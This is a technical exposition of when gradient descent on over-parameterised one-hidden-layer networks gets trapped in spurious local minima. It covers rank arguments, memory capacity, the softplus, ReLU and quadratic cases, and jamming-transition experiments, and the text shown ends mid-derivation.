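# Spurious local minima in over-parameterised one-hidden-layer networks: how often they occur as parameters outnumber samples

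## Spurious local minima, parameter counts and sample size

A neural network with one hidden layer predicts one number from a list of d input numbers. Each of its k hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to that sum. The prediction is a weighted sum of the k results. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions as close as possible to the known labels of n sample inputs. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Because the method uses only local information, it can stop at a spurious local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though another setting has a lower error.

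Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, cite a 1989 example by Sontag and Sussmann of spurious local minima in a network with no hidden units. Finding the best weights is NP-hard in the worst case, even for very small networks. Yet, as Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017) observe in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, simple gradient methods do find the best fit for networks with more weights than samples. The usual explanation is that the extra weights either remove the spurious minima (the strong version) or leave them in place but make random starts seldom lead to them (the weak version). Which version holds depends on the activation, the labels and which quantity the weights outnumber.

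### The model and its loss

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to k.

Here w_j is the vector of d weights from the inputs to hidden unit j, v_j is the weight from that unit to the output, and φ is the activation. For sample inputs x_1, …, x_n with labels y_1, …, y_n, the residual r is the vector of prediction errors r_i = f(x_i) − y_i, and the loss is

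L = (1/2n) Σ_i r_i².

This is the empirical loss, an average over the training samples. Some theoretical work instead uses the population loss, the expected squared error over the whole distribution of inputs, which amounts to training on infinitely many samples. At every step, gradient descent replaces each weight θ with θ − α ∂L/∂θ, where the step size α is a small positive number. As α approaches zero, the weights follow a smooth curve, the gradient flow, which is often easier to analyse.

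Four activations account for most of the results on this question. The constant b > 0 sets how sharply the first two bend.

| Activation | φ(z) | Slope φ′(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | (1/b) log(1 + e^(bz)) | 1/(1 + e^(−bz)) |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−bz)) | b φ(z)(1 − φ(z)) |
| Quadratic | z² | 2z |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 |

Softplus is a smooth approximation of ReLU. The two differ most at z = 0, by (log 2)/b, or about 0.07 when b = 10. Softplus and the sigmoid are strictly increasing everywhere, whereas ReLU is constant for z ≤ 0.

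The labels are usually either generated by a planted network or random. A planted network, or teacher, is a fixed network with k* hidden units whose outputs serve as labels for the network being trained, the student. A student with the same activation and at least k* hidden units can in principle reach zero loss by copying the teacher's weights and setting the output weights of any spare units to zero. Random labels are unrelated to the inputs, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

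### Local minima and saddle points

A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest attainable loss. A critical point is a setting where the gradient of the loss is zero. A local minimum is a setting where no sufficiently small change of the weights lowers the loss, and it is spurious if another setting has a lower loss. A saddle point is a critical point where arbitrarily small changes can lower the loss.

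Even a network with one weight can have spurious local minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) mentions the loss (1 − ReLU(w))², which belongs to a single ReLU unit that should output 1. For positive w the loss is (1 − w)², which is zero at w = 1. For negative w the unit outputs zero and the loss is constant at 1, so every negative w is a spurious local minimum. Gradient descent that starts at a negative w never moves. If the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all runs therefore fail, however small the steps. A strictly increasing activation removes the spurious minima in this example. With softplus at b = 1, the slope of the loss is zero only where the output equals 1, at w = log(e − 1) ≈ 0.54, and gradient descent moves towards that point from any start.

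A single linear unit with input weight w, output weight v and loss (1 − vw)² has a saddle at v = w = 0, where both partial derivatives are zero and the loss is 1. Increasing v and w together lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it. With small steps, gradient descent converges to this saddle only if it starts exactly on the line w = −v, which has probability zero for a random start.

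Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved a general version. Their theorem concerns strict saddles, which have a direction of strictly negative curvature, and assumes a twice continuously differentiable loss and a small enough constant step. Near a strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, so they have zero volume. Each gradient step is a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse, so the set of all earlier points that lead onto the surface has zero volume too. This first proof covers every saddle at once only if the saddles are countable, but the critical points of over-parameterised networks tend to form continuous families. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to critical points that are not isolated. The guarantee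 does not ensure that the local minimum reached is global, and it does not cover ReLU losses, which have kinks.

### Two meanings of "too many parameters"

Researchers use "over-parameterised" in two senses. Here it always means that the number of trained parameters p exceeds the number of samples n. Elsewhere it can mean that the student has more hidden units than the planted network (k > k*), whatever the sample size. "Extra width" is a clearer name for that second sense.

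Even the first comparison depends on which weights one counts. Take n = 100 samples with d = 10 inputs each:

| Hidden units k | Hidden weights kd | With output weights k(d + 1) | With a bias per hidden unit as well, k(d + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 88 | 96 |
| 9 | 90 | 99 | 108 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| 20 | 200 | 220 | 240 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 |

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues count kd parameters, which equals n at ten hidden units. If training also adjusts the output weights, then p = k(d + 1), and ten units give 110 parameters for 100 samples. Also giving each unit a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, moves the crossing to nine units. The definition of "over-parameterised" makes a much larger difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* that much of the theory uses the word for networks whose width is at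 least n, which have at least nd weights. By parameter count, the crossing comes near width n/d. In the example, these widths are a hundred and ten hidden units, and a theorem about the hundred-unit network may have no bearing on the ten-unit one.

Extra width is the relevant quantity when data are plentiful. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, define over-parameterisation as the ratio of student width to planted width and train on a large data set. By this definition, a student with eight hidden units is over-parameterised by a factor of two if the planted network has four. With two inputs, biases and an output constant, that student has only 33 parameters, far fewer than the number of samples in a data set of a few thousand. Under the population loss, comparing parameters with samples is meaningless because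 no finite number of parameters exceeds an infinite sample. A network can also have more parameters than samples but no extra width. For example, a student with 20 hidden units that learns from a planted network of 20 units, on 100 samples in ten dimensions, has 220 parameters.

Having more parameters than samples and having more units than the planted network also help in different ways. When p exceeds n, many weight settings that compute quite different functions can fit all n samples, so the student can reach zero loss without resembling the planted network. With extra width and abundant data, zero loss requires the student to reproduce the planted function, and the spare units make it more likely that some unit starts near each planted one.

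### The rank argument

The case for p above n rests largely on a short piece of linear algebra. Differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂w_j = (1/n) Σ_i r_i v_j φ′(w_j·x_i) x_i and ∂L/∂v_j = (1/n) Σ_i r_i φ(w_j·x_i).

Each derivative is a sum over samples of the residual times the derivative of one prediction. Collect the latter in the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per weight and one column per sample, so that column i holds the derivatives of f(x_i) with respect to all p weights. The two formulas then become one:

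∇L = (1/n) J r.

At a critical point Jr = 0. Written out, this is a combination of the n columns of J, with the residuals as coefficients, that adds up to zero. If J has rank n, its columns are linearly independent, and the only such combination has all coefficients zero. Hence r = 0, every prediction equals its label, the loss is zero, and the point is a global minimum. Karhadkar and colleagues state this as a lemma for any model with squared loss, at any critical point where the predictions are differentiable. (Soltanolkotabi and colleagues define J with the kd rows for the hidden weights only. The k rows for the output weights can raise the rank but never lower it.)

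Geometrically, a small change δ in the weights moves the vector of predictions by Jᵀδ. When J has rank n, a suitable δ can move the predictions in any direction, including straight towards the labels, which lowers the loss unless the residual is already zero.

By the same argument, J must have rank below n at any spurious minimum that is a differentiable point, because the loss there is positive and so the residual is not zero. This condition always holds when p is below n, since J has only p rows, but once p reaches n it restricts where spurious minima can occur. In the one-weight ReLU example, J is a single number, the slope of ReLU, which is zero for negative w, so J is rank-deficient there.

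J can lose rank in several ways even when a network has ample weights. If two hidden units share a weight vector, their corresponding rows in J are multiples of each other. The rank is therefore at most m(d + 1) when the units have only m distinct weight vectors. For example, 20 units in ten dimensions with only nine distinct weight vectors give a rank of at most 99, one short of full rank for 100 samples. The d rows for a unit's hidden weights are also zero if its output weight is zero, or if it is a ReLU unit that is inactive on every sample.

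### Why such points are exceptional

With smooth activations such as softplus or sigmoid, if the matrix J has rank n at one setting of the weights, it has rank n at almost all settings. J has rank n exactly when at least one of its n-by-n submatrices has a non-zero determinant, so the sum of the squares of these determinants is zero where J is rank-deficient and positive everywhere else. This sum is a real analytic function of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. A real analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a closed set of measure zero, and a single full-rank setting rules out the first case.

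Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, used this route to compute the rank exactly. For activations of this kind, the part of J for the hidden weights has rank min{kd, n} for generic weights and inputs, provided no output weight is zero. "Generic" means the exceptions form a set of measure zero. Two identical inputs are one exception, because they produce identical columns in J and rule out full rank. For generic inputs and kd at least n, a random initialisation from any continuous distribution starts at a full-rank point with probability one.

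ReLU units do not share this property. Their slope is a step function, so the hidden part of J depends on which units are active on which samples, apart from scaling by the output weights. That pattern is constant across regions of weight space, so J can be rank-deficient throughout regions of positive volume, such as the negative half-line in the one-weight example.

### Why training may still end there

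The fact that rank-deficient points have zero volume does not show that gradient descent on a smooth network avoids them. The same argument would rule out reaching global minima, which also have zero volume. Fitting n labels exactly imposes n equations on the p weights, so the solutions typically form a surface of dimension p − n. For example, the only minimum of the loss (1 − w)² is a single point, yet every run with sensible steps ends there. The relevant volume is that of the basin of attraction, the set of starts from which training converges to the point. This volume is zero for a strict saddle, but an isolated local minimum of a smooth loss, whether spurious or global, attracts every start in some small ball around it.

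Full rank at the start also does not guarantee full rank throughout training. Zhang and colleagues describe how the standard proofs for very wide networks assume a width that is a large enough power of n for the weights to barely move during training, so J stays close to its initial, full-rank value. This argument does not cover networks with width near n/d. Their weights can move far from the start and stop at a critical point with a singular Jacobian and a high loss, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments stochastic gradient descent did perform badly on narrow networks.

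Training can also be slow when J is only close to rank-deficient. If σ is the smallest singular value of J, which measures its distance from rank deficiency, then the formula for the gradient implies |∇L|² ≥ (2σ²/n) L. The gradient must therefore be steep at high loss when σ is large, but the bound is weak when σ is tiny, and training can then crawl at high loss without ever reaching the exceptional set.

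Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, argue that a rank-deficient region redirects gradient flow unpredictably, while ordinary gradient descent, because it takes finite steps, almost surely crosses a set of measure zero without landing on it. They see this as a reason for caution about the theory, since the flow may no longer describe what the algorithm does after such a crossing. Their own rank results require more input dimensions than samples, so those results do not cover the example with 100 samples in ten dimensions.

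The converse of the rank argument nearly holds. Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, considers a weight setting where the predictions and their derivatives together fail to span the space of label vectors, and proves that uncountably many label vectors make that setting a saddle point or a spurious minimum with arbitrarily bad loss. In a network with trained output weights, the prediction vector is already a combination of the derivatives, since f = Σ_j v_j ∂f/∂v_j, so the condition is that J has rank below n. For fixed inputs, a weight setting is therefore a bad critical point for some labels exactly when J is rank-deficient. Rank alone does not determine whether a particular task has such labels. Christof concludes that over-parameterisation can reduce the problem but not remove it.

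### How many samples a network can fit

The rank argument shows that a full-rank critical point has zero loss, but not that a parameter setting with zero loss exists. Zhang and colleagues split the training error into an expressive error, the lowest loss the network can attain, and an optimisation error, the gap between that loss and the one training reaches. Only the optimisation error indicates a spurious minimum or some other failure of training, so one needs to know when the expressive error is zero.

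The relevant quantity is the memory capacity, the largest n for which the network can fit arbitrary labels on generic inputs. The idea goes back to Cover in 1965. According to *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (2024), Baum proved a capacity result for step-function units with ±1 labels in 1988, Huang and Huang proved one for sigmoid units with real-valued labels in 1991, and results for ReLU followed in 2019 and 2020.

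For smooth activations, Madden and Thrampoulidis determined how many samples a one-hidden-layer network can memorise, up to a factor of about two. Their network has a bias in each hidden unit, so p = k(d + 2). If k is even and kd ≥ 2n, the network can fit every label vector exactly, for all inputs outside a closed set of measure zero. If p < n, the label vectors it can fit form a set of measure zero. A smooth network with p parameters can thus memorise at least roughly p/2 generic samples and no more than p. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a width of 2n/d is sufficient for inputs from a continuous distribution.

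The lower limit on width comes from Sard's theorem: with fewer parameters than samples J has rank below n everywhere, and the outputs of such a map fill no volume. The construction for the other direction starts from a network with k/2 hidden units, a weight setting W₀ where J has rank n, and the corresponding prediction vector F(W₀). Because of the full rank, some nearby setting W moves the predictions a small fraction ε of the way towards the labels y, so that F(W) = F(W₀) + ε(y − F(W₀)). Solving for y gives

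y = (1/ε) F(W) − ((1 − ε)/ε) F(W₀).

The right-hand side is a network with k hidden units, half with weights W and half with W₀, that fits the labels exactly. Its output weights are of order 1/ε, and its hidden units form nearly identical pairs whose contributions almost cancel. There is no particular reason to expect gradient descent from an ordinary initialisation to find this solution.

For 100 samples in ten dimensions, 20 hidden units with biases are enough to fit arbitrary labels exactly, and eight are too few. Between those widths, neither theorem determines whether an exact fit exists, so a run on random labels that stops at a positive loss may have found a spurious minimum or the best possible fit. Planted labels avoid this ambiguity because a student at least as wide as the planted network always has a zero-loss solution.

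Polynomial activations need a separate condition, because with them p > n does not guarantee that the network can fit the data. A quadratic network computes xᵀAx, where A = Σ_j v_j w_j w_jᵀ is a symmetric d-by-d matrix. In ten dimensions A has only 55 free entries, so the network cannot fit 100 arbitrary labels, however many units it has.

### Existence and arrival

The architecture, inputs and labels determine the loss, and therefore whether it has a spurious minimum. Whether training ends in one also depends on the distribution of starting weights and on the algorithm, including its step size. Sandbrink and colleagues draw this distinction for planted networks. Two planted networks of the same size can differ in difficulty because one produces more suboptimal minima, or because its suboptimal minima have larger basins. They measure difficulty by the success rate, the probability over random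 starts (and random training data) that the student reaches the global minimum.

Proof that spurious minima exist leaves open whether training gets trapped in them. Ding and colleagues proved that for smooth activations such as sigmoid and softplus, and generic inputs whose dimension is small relative to √n, where n is the number of samples, some labels give rise to spurious minima at any width of two or more hidden units. They add that this does not necessarily make over-parameterised networks hard to train. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) proved that the population loss has spurious minima when the student and planted networks both have between 6 and 20 hidden units. Its experiments found that gradient descent does get trapped in them, with a probability that seems to rise towards 1 as the networks grow. Giving the student extra hidden units appeared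 to be a very effective remedy.

Repeated training runs can estimate how often training ends at a spurious minimum, but they cannot prove that none exist. In an experiment with softplus networks and 100 samples, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues counted a planted network as free of spurious minima when all ten random starts reached the global minimum. If spurious minima capture a fraction q of starts, ten independent runs all miss them with probability (1 − q)^10, which is about 90 per cent for q = 0.01 and still 35 per cent for q = 0.1. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten successes exclude only values of q above roughly 0.26. More runs tighten this bound, but no finite number brings it to zero, so spurious minima with very small basins could still exist undetected.

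A failed run may be on a plateau rather than at a spurious minimum. The one-weight loss has no spurious minimum when softplus with b = 1 replaces ReLU. But from w = −10 with step size 0.1, ten thousand steps of gradient descent move the weight only to about −9.9 and leave the loss at 0.9999. The run looks like one that has stopped at a minimum, and it would need about 110,000 steps to leave the plateau.

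## A softplus network fitted to 100 samples

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues measured how often training fails as the parameters of a small softplus network come to outnumber its samples. They used n = 100 samples and softplus with b = 10. The inputs were independent standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. A planted network with k hidden units generated the labels. Its output weights were all one, and its hidden weights were drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. The trained network also had k hidden units. Its hidden weights were initialised from the same distribution, and each output weight started at +1 or −1 with equal probability. Gradient descent adjusted both layers.

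For each pair of k and d, they generated ten planted networks and trained ten students on each, giving 100 runs per pair. They counted a planted network as free of spurious minima if all ten students reached the global minimum. They then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1, to the share of planted networks that met this criterion.

The student can always copy the planted network, so a solution with lower loss existed in every failed run, even when the student had fewer parameters than samples.

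### Where the transition falls

One sweep varied the number of hidden units with the input dimension fixed at ten, and the other varied the input dimension with the number of hidden units fixed at ten. In both sweeps, runs rarely passed in small networks and always passed in slightly larger ones.

| Sweep | Point on the curve | Hidden weights kd | All weights k(d + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, k varies | Half of planted networks pass, k = 11.40 | 114 | 125 |
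| d = 10, k varies | Every run succeeds from k = 13 | 130 | 143 |
| k = 10, d varies | Half of planted networks pass, d = 10.70 | 107 | 117 |
| k = 10, d varies | Every run succeeds from d = 12 | 120 | 130 |

Training moved both the hidden and output weights, so p counts both, and the fitted curves cross one half at 1.25 and 1.17 parameters per sample. Counting only the hidden weights, they cross at 1.14 and 1.07. Having more parameters than samples was not quite enough to reach one half, since both curves are still below it at k = d = 10, where p = 110.

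The gap between the two sweeps is too small to interpret. The fitted probability is below one half for eleven units in ten dimensions (121 parameters) but above one half for ten units in eleven dimensions (120 parameters). Each plotted share comes from only ten planted networks, so its standard error near one half is about 0.16. The data support a transition between 1.1 and 1.3 parameters per sample, but they cannot show whether an extra input dimension helps more than an extra hidden unit.

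### What the ten-start test measures

The curves plot the probability that ten starts in a row all reach the global minimum, not the success rate of a single start. If every run had the same success rate s at the point where a curve crosses 1/2, then s^10 = 1/2 and s is about 0.93. In a setting where half of all runs succeed, all ten starts would succeed for about one in a thousand planted networks, and with s = 0.8 for about one in nine. The transition therefore appears at larger networks than it would in a plot of the success rate.

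The figure of 0.93 assumes that all planted networks of a given size are equally hard. If every start succeeded on one half of them and every start failed on the other, half would still pass, but the average success rate would be only 0.5. The crossing is compatible with any average from 0.5 to 0.93. The lower limit holds because s^10 is never larger than s, and the upper limit because the tenth power is convex. The number of successful runs out of 100 would have narrowed this range, but Soltanolkotabi and colleagues plot only the share of planted networks that passed.

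At the upper end, all 100 runs succeeded. If the runs were independent and equally likely to fail, a failure rate of 3 per cent would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. The statement that every run succeeds from k = 13 is therefore compatible with spurious minima that trap one start in forty. The bound is weaker if planted networks differ in difficulty, because the 100 runs involve only ten of them. By the same calculation as for ten starts, success on all ten cannot rule out that a quarter of planted networks are troublesome.

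### Slow runs and true minima

The test counts a run that was merely slow to converge as evidence of a spurious minimum. The description of the experiment gives no step size, number of steps or loss threshold, so it is unclear how often this happened.

Slow convergence is most likely at the transition. Near a zero-loss solution, the loss shrinks at a rate proportional to σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian J. For a p-by-n matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, σ is roughly √p − √n. The entries of a network's Jacobian are not independent, so this estimate gives only an order of magnitude. With n = 100, σ² ≈ 0.24 for ten hidden units (p = 110) and σ² ≈ 3.8 for thirteen (p = 143). The last stage of training would then need about sixteen times as many steps with ten units as with thirteen. Training for a fixed number of steps could therefore produce a transition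 like the one observed even if no run had stopped at a spurious local minimum.

Later experimenters have tried to rule this out. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues accept a run as finished only if the norm of the gradient is below a set threshold, the loss has stopped changing, and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian) has no negative eigenvalue, which excludes most saddle points. The 2017 experiment has no such checks, so its curves are best read as the probability that gradient descent reaches zero loss within some unstated training budget.

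### A target that grows with the student

The student and the planted network always have the same number of hidden units, so the extra width is always zero, and each step along the horizontal axis changes the task as well as the student. Going from ten to thirteen hidden units raises the student's parameter count from 110 to 143, but it also adds three units to the function the student must fit and raises the average label from about 4 to about 5. Increasing d also changes the task, because it adds entries to the planted weights. Reducing n with k and d fixed would have raised p/n without changing the planted network.

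A student that reaches zero loss has not necessarily found the planted weights, and its initial output weights make it unlikely to have done so. All planted output weights are positive, but about half of the student's start negative. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) uses the known fact that v_j² − |w_j|² stays constant for every hidden unit of a ReLU network under gradient flow. If |v_j| is larger than |w_j| at the start, v_j can never pass through zero, so it keeps its sign. In ten dimensions, with v_j = ±1 and hidden weights of variance 1/10, a little over half of all units start this way. More than a quarter of the units would then be stuck with a negative output weight. In about 99 starts out of 100, a student with thirteen units would have at least one such unit and so could not become a copy of the planted network.

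Softplus with b = 10 obeys the invariant only approximately, so this mechanism is plausible but not established. If it holds, most of the successful runs fitted the 100 labels with some function other than the planted one. It would also help to explain why the transition occurs just above p = n. With fewer parameters than samples, the planted network is typically the only exact fit apart from reorderings of its units, and the signs of the output weights would keep most starts from reaching it. Once p exceeds n, there is a whole surface of other exact fits. A student whose output weights all started positive might show its transition at a different p.

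### Random labels

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues also ran a version without a planted network. They drew the inputs and labels from standard Gaussian distributions, again with n = 100 and d = 10, and plotted the square root of the loss against gradient steps for several widths. They report that gradient descent finds a global minimum with zero error when kd > 1.5n, which here means more than 15 hidden units.

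The network they describe cannot do this. Its output is the sum of φ(w_j·x) over the hidden units, with every output weight equal to one. Softplus is positive everywhere, so the output is always positive, while about half of the Gaussian labels are negative. The best the network can do on a negative label is to output almost zero, which leaves an error as large as the label. Even with a perfect fit to all positive labels, the average loss would be at least about one quarter, and the plotted square root would level off near 0.5.

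The runs must therefore have used a different network from the one in the text. It most likely had output weights of both signs, as in the planted experiment. The formula in the June 2018 revision still sets all output weights to one. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues published the article online in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* a few weeks later, and in print in February 2019. The plot's caption writes the loss as a function of both the output and the hidden weights, so it is also unclear whether training moved the output weights. With 15 hidden units, p is 150 if they stayed fixed and 165 if they were trained.

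Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, repeated the random-label test with a network that can fit negative labels. They fixed half of the output weights at a positive constant and the other half at its negative, and trained only the hidden weights, so p = kd. The inputs were random points on the unit sphere. They scanned k and d up to 25 with n = 100 and n = 200, and ran ten starts for every pair, with softplus (b = 1) and with ReLU. A run counted as a success if the norm of the residual fell below 0.25 per cent of the norm of the label vector within 15,000 steps.

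The success region begins almost exactly at the curve kd = n, and it follows the curve more closely for n = 200 than for n = 100. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi conclude that (1 + ε)n parameters, for some small ε, may be enough to fit random labels. Their theorem requires kd of order n², so it does not explain success near kd = n.

Almost no label vector has an exact fit below the curve, so failures there are not evidence of spurious minima. The few failures above it might be. At these sizes, gradient descent fits random labels nearly as soon as the parameter count allows a fit. However, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out that the transition may fall elsewhere for worst-case data, for example when two nearly identical inputs have different labels.

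### A sharper transition in larger networks

Dana and colleagues measured the same transition for ReLU networks at a larger scale. They trained both layers of one-hidden-layer networks on random inputs in 100 dimensions, with labels of random sign and magnitudes between 1 and 2. The number of samples ranged from 2,500 to 3,500, with 25 runs at each value. Their width formula gives 38 or 39 hidden units over this range.

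Runs were very likely to reach zero loss with up to 2,900 samples, but almost none did with 3,100 or more. The network has 39 units and 3,939 parameters, so the change occurs between 1.36 and 1.27 parameters per sample, with a midpoint of about 1.3. The runs with 3,100 or more samples came close to a fit, with a final loss of about 0.6 per cent of the initial value.

Dana and colleagues add that a network that fits all samples exactly exists whenever n is below some constant times kd. They conclude that the transition occurs because training stops finding global minima while they still exist. It is less clear whether training then ends at a spurious minimum, because their formula for the training time gives only about 1,500 gradient steps at this size. They also counted a run as converged as soon as the sum of its squared errors fell below 1, a looser standard than Oymak and Soltanolkotabi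 used.

Dana and colleagues ran two further sweeps to test whether the ratio of parameters to samples, p/n, determines where the transition occurs. With 30 hidden units and d between 10 and 100, the largest n that training could fit grew in proportion to d, as a fixed ratio predicts. With d = 30 and widths from 50 to 400, it grew more slowly than the width, so wider networks needed more parameters per sample. The sweeps did not show whether this growth with width follows a power law or a logarithm. Limited training time may explain part of the slower growth, and for networks of this kind no single value of p/n marks the transition at all widths.

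### The jamming transition

Physicists have studied the boundary between fitting and failing as an analogue of jamming. As more particles are packed into a box, they reach a density at which they can no longer avoid overlapping and become a rigid solid. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) apply this analogy to neural networks in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*. The weights correspond to the particle positions, an unfitted sample to an overlap, and the number of samples per parameter to the density.

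Their setting differs from the softplus experiment. The labels are ±1 and independent of the inputs. The networks have two, three or five hidden layers, mostly of ReLU units. The main loss per sample is the quadratic hinge, ½ max(0, ½ − y f(x))², which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least ½. To locate the transition, Geiger and colleagues started with a network wide enough to fit all the samples and narrowed it until training could no longer fit them within a set number of steps.

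The smallest sufficient parameter count grew in proportion to the number of samples and hardly depended on the depth or the input dimension. For networks with about 8,000 parameters, the transition occurred between 2.8 and 2.9 samples per parameter, or about 0.35 parameters per sample. This is far below the values for the squared loss, where every sample adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. With the hinge loss, samples that the network already classifies with the required margin add no equation. Just past the transition, Geiger and colleagues counted about 0.75 unsatisfied samples per parameter, which is roughly a quarter of all samples. There were thus still fewer active equations than weights, even though there were almost three times as many samples as weights.

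The results also depended heavily on training time. Between 2.8 and 2.9 samples per parameter, the runs were still changing after ten million steps. With the cross-entropy loss, another common loss for classification, short training on large data sets always left errors, and a transition appeared only with longer training. In a network of tanh units with too few parameters to fit its data, the Hessian still had 11 tiny negative eigenvalues after ten million steps and 6 after a hundred million, so the network had not yet reached a local minimum in the strict sense.

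Geiger and colleagues support the measurements with an argument for why bad minima should disappear once the parameters sufficiently outnumber the samples. The same steps apply to the squared loss. Its Hessian satisfies

n∇²L = JJᵀ + R, with R = Σ_i r_i ∇²f(x_i),

where ∇²f(x_i) is the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th prediction. The matrix JJᵀ has rank at most n, so for p > n there are at least p − n independent directions along which it contributes no curvature. Suppose that R has negative eigenvalues in a fraction C₀ of the p dimensions. Once C₀p is larger than n, the space of directions with negative curvature in R and the space of directions that JJᵀ leaves flat are too large to avoid each other. They share a direction, the loss curves downwards along it, and the point is not a minimum. A minimum with positive loss can therefore exist only if p ≤ n/C₀. At zero loss all residuals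 vanish, R is zero, and the argument imposes no restriction.

For random labels and ReLU units, Geiger and colleagues argue that C₀ = 1/2, and for tanh units they measured 0.43, which puts the limit at about 2.3n. ReLU losses have kinks that can stabilise a point that would be unstable under a smooth loss. They estimated that kinks stabilise between 21 and 25 per cent of the directions, which loosens the ReLU limit from 2n to 4n. All the transitions measured with small one-hidden-layer networks, between 1 and 1.3 parameters per sample, are within these limits.

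The argument's weak point is its assumption about R, which Geiger and colleagues support with measurements and a non-rigorous symmetry argument. The assumption cannot hold at every critical point, because the spurious minima that Ding and colleagues found for softplus and sigmoid networks persist at any width. At such a minimum in a wide enough network, R must have far fewer negative eigenvalues than the argument requires. The assumption may still describe the points where training from random weights typically slows down.

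### Labels with structure, and a gap before the limit

The transition is cleanest with random labels. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) compared these with labels that depend on the input. They reduced each handwritten digit from MNIST to ten numbers and trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. The number of parameters at the transition was much smaller than for random data and grew more slowly than the number of samples, perhaps levelling off altogether. The ratio p/n at the transition is therefore not constant for structured labels, and they object to the common assumption that the transition occurs where p equals n.

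Spigler and colleagues also attribute the blurred transition to small size. In a small problem, the critical parameter count varies from one random start to the next, and they expect the relative variation to vanish as the network and data set grow. This agrees with the one-hidden-layer measurements, in which the transition is gradual at 100 samples, clearer at 200 and almost a step at 3,000.

*Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) reports that gradient descent on the full training set stops reaching zero training error at about 1.8 samples per weight. Such solutions exist up to about 2.65 samples per weight, according to an earlier calculation, so training needed nearly one and a half times the minimum number of weights. Between these values, gradient descent fails to find solutions that exist, as one would expect from spurious minima or regions of the loss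 where descent is very slow.

| Study | Network and labels | Parameters per sample at the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | One hidden layer, softplus, planted labels, squared loss | 1.17 to 1.25 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, softplus and ReLU, random labels, squared loss | About 1 |
| Dana and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU, random labels, squared loss | About 1.3 |
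| Geiger and colleagues | Two to five hidden layers, mostly ReLU, random ±1 labels, hinge loss | About 0.35 |
| *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* | Training error only, full-batch gradient descent | About 0.56 |

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result on images. They trained a network from new random weights on larger and larger sets of samples and recorded the largest set it classified perfectly. When training failed, they tried three more random starts before accepting the failure. Their fully connected networks fitted far fewer randomly labelled images than they had parameters, although the number of images grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of samples, fitted more samples than gradient descent on the whole set.

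Slow convergence is less likely to explain the shortfall here than in the softplus experiment, because these runs had to pass the tests for a minimum. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the minima that training can reach. Comparison with Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, who used random inputs, suggests that the type of input matters a great deal, although the two studies also differ in loss, depth and network size.

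No theory yet predicts these numbers for networks with trained hidden layers. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, rigorous descriptions of the transition exist for linear regression, kernel methods and networks with fixed random hidden weights, but there is still no complete account of nonlinear deep networks. The review describes the transition as the point where zero-loss solutions first appear. This description fits random labels but not the planted softplus problem, where a zero-loss solution exists at every sample size and only the chance of reaching it changes.

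## Quadratic units: a case where every local minimum is global

For the quadratic activation φ(z) = z², Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that every local minimum of the empirical loss is global if the network is wide enough. They fix the output weights v_j and train only the hidden weights. At least d of the output weights must be positive and at least d negative, so the width must be at least 2d. Under these conditions, every saddle point also has a direction of strictly negative curvature. Both results hold for any inputs and any labels. For almost all inputs, the global minimum also has zero loss if d ≤ n ≤ cd², where c is a fixed constant.

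The width condition depends on the input dimension, not on the number of samples. With ten inputs, a network with 20 hidden units (ten of each sign) has 200 trained weights, and its loss has no spurious minimum whether there are 100 samples or a million. The number of samples matters only for whether the global minimum is zero.

### The loss as a function of a matrix

Let W be the k-by-d matrix whose rows are the hidden weight vectors. The matrix A in the network's output xᵀAx is then Wᵀdiag(v)W = Σ_j v_j w_j w_jᵀ. As a function of A, the loss is

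g(A) = (1/2n) Σ_i (x_iᵀAx_i − y_i)²,

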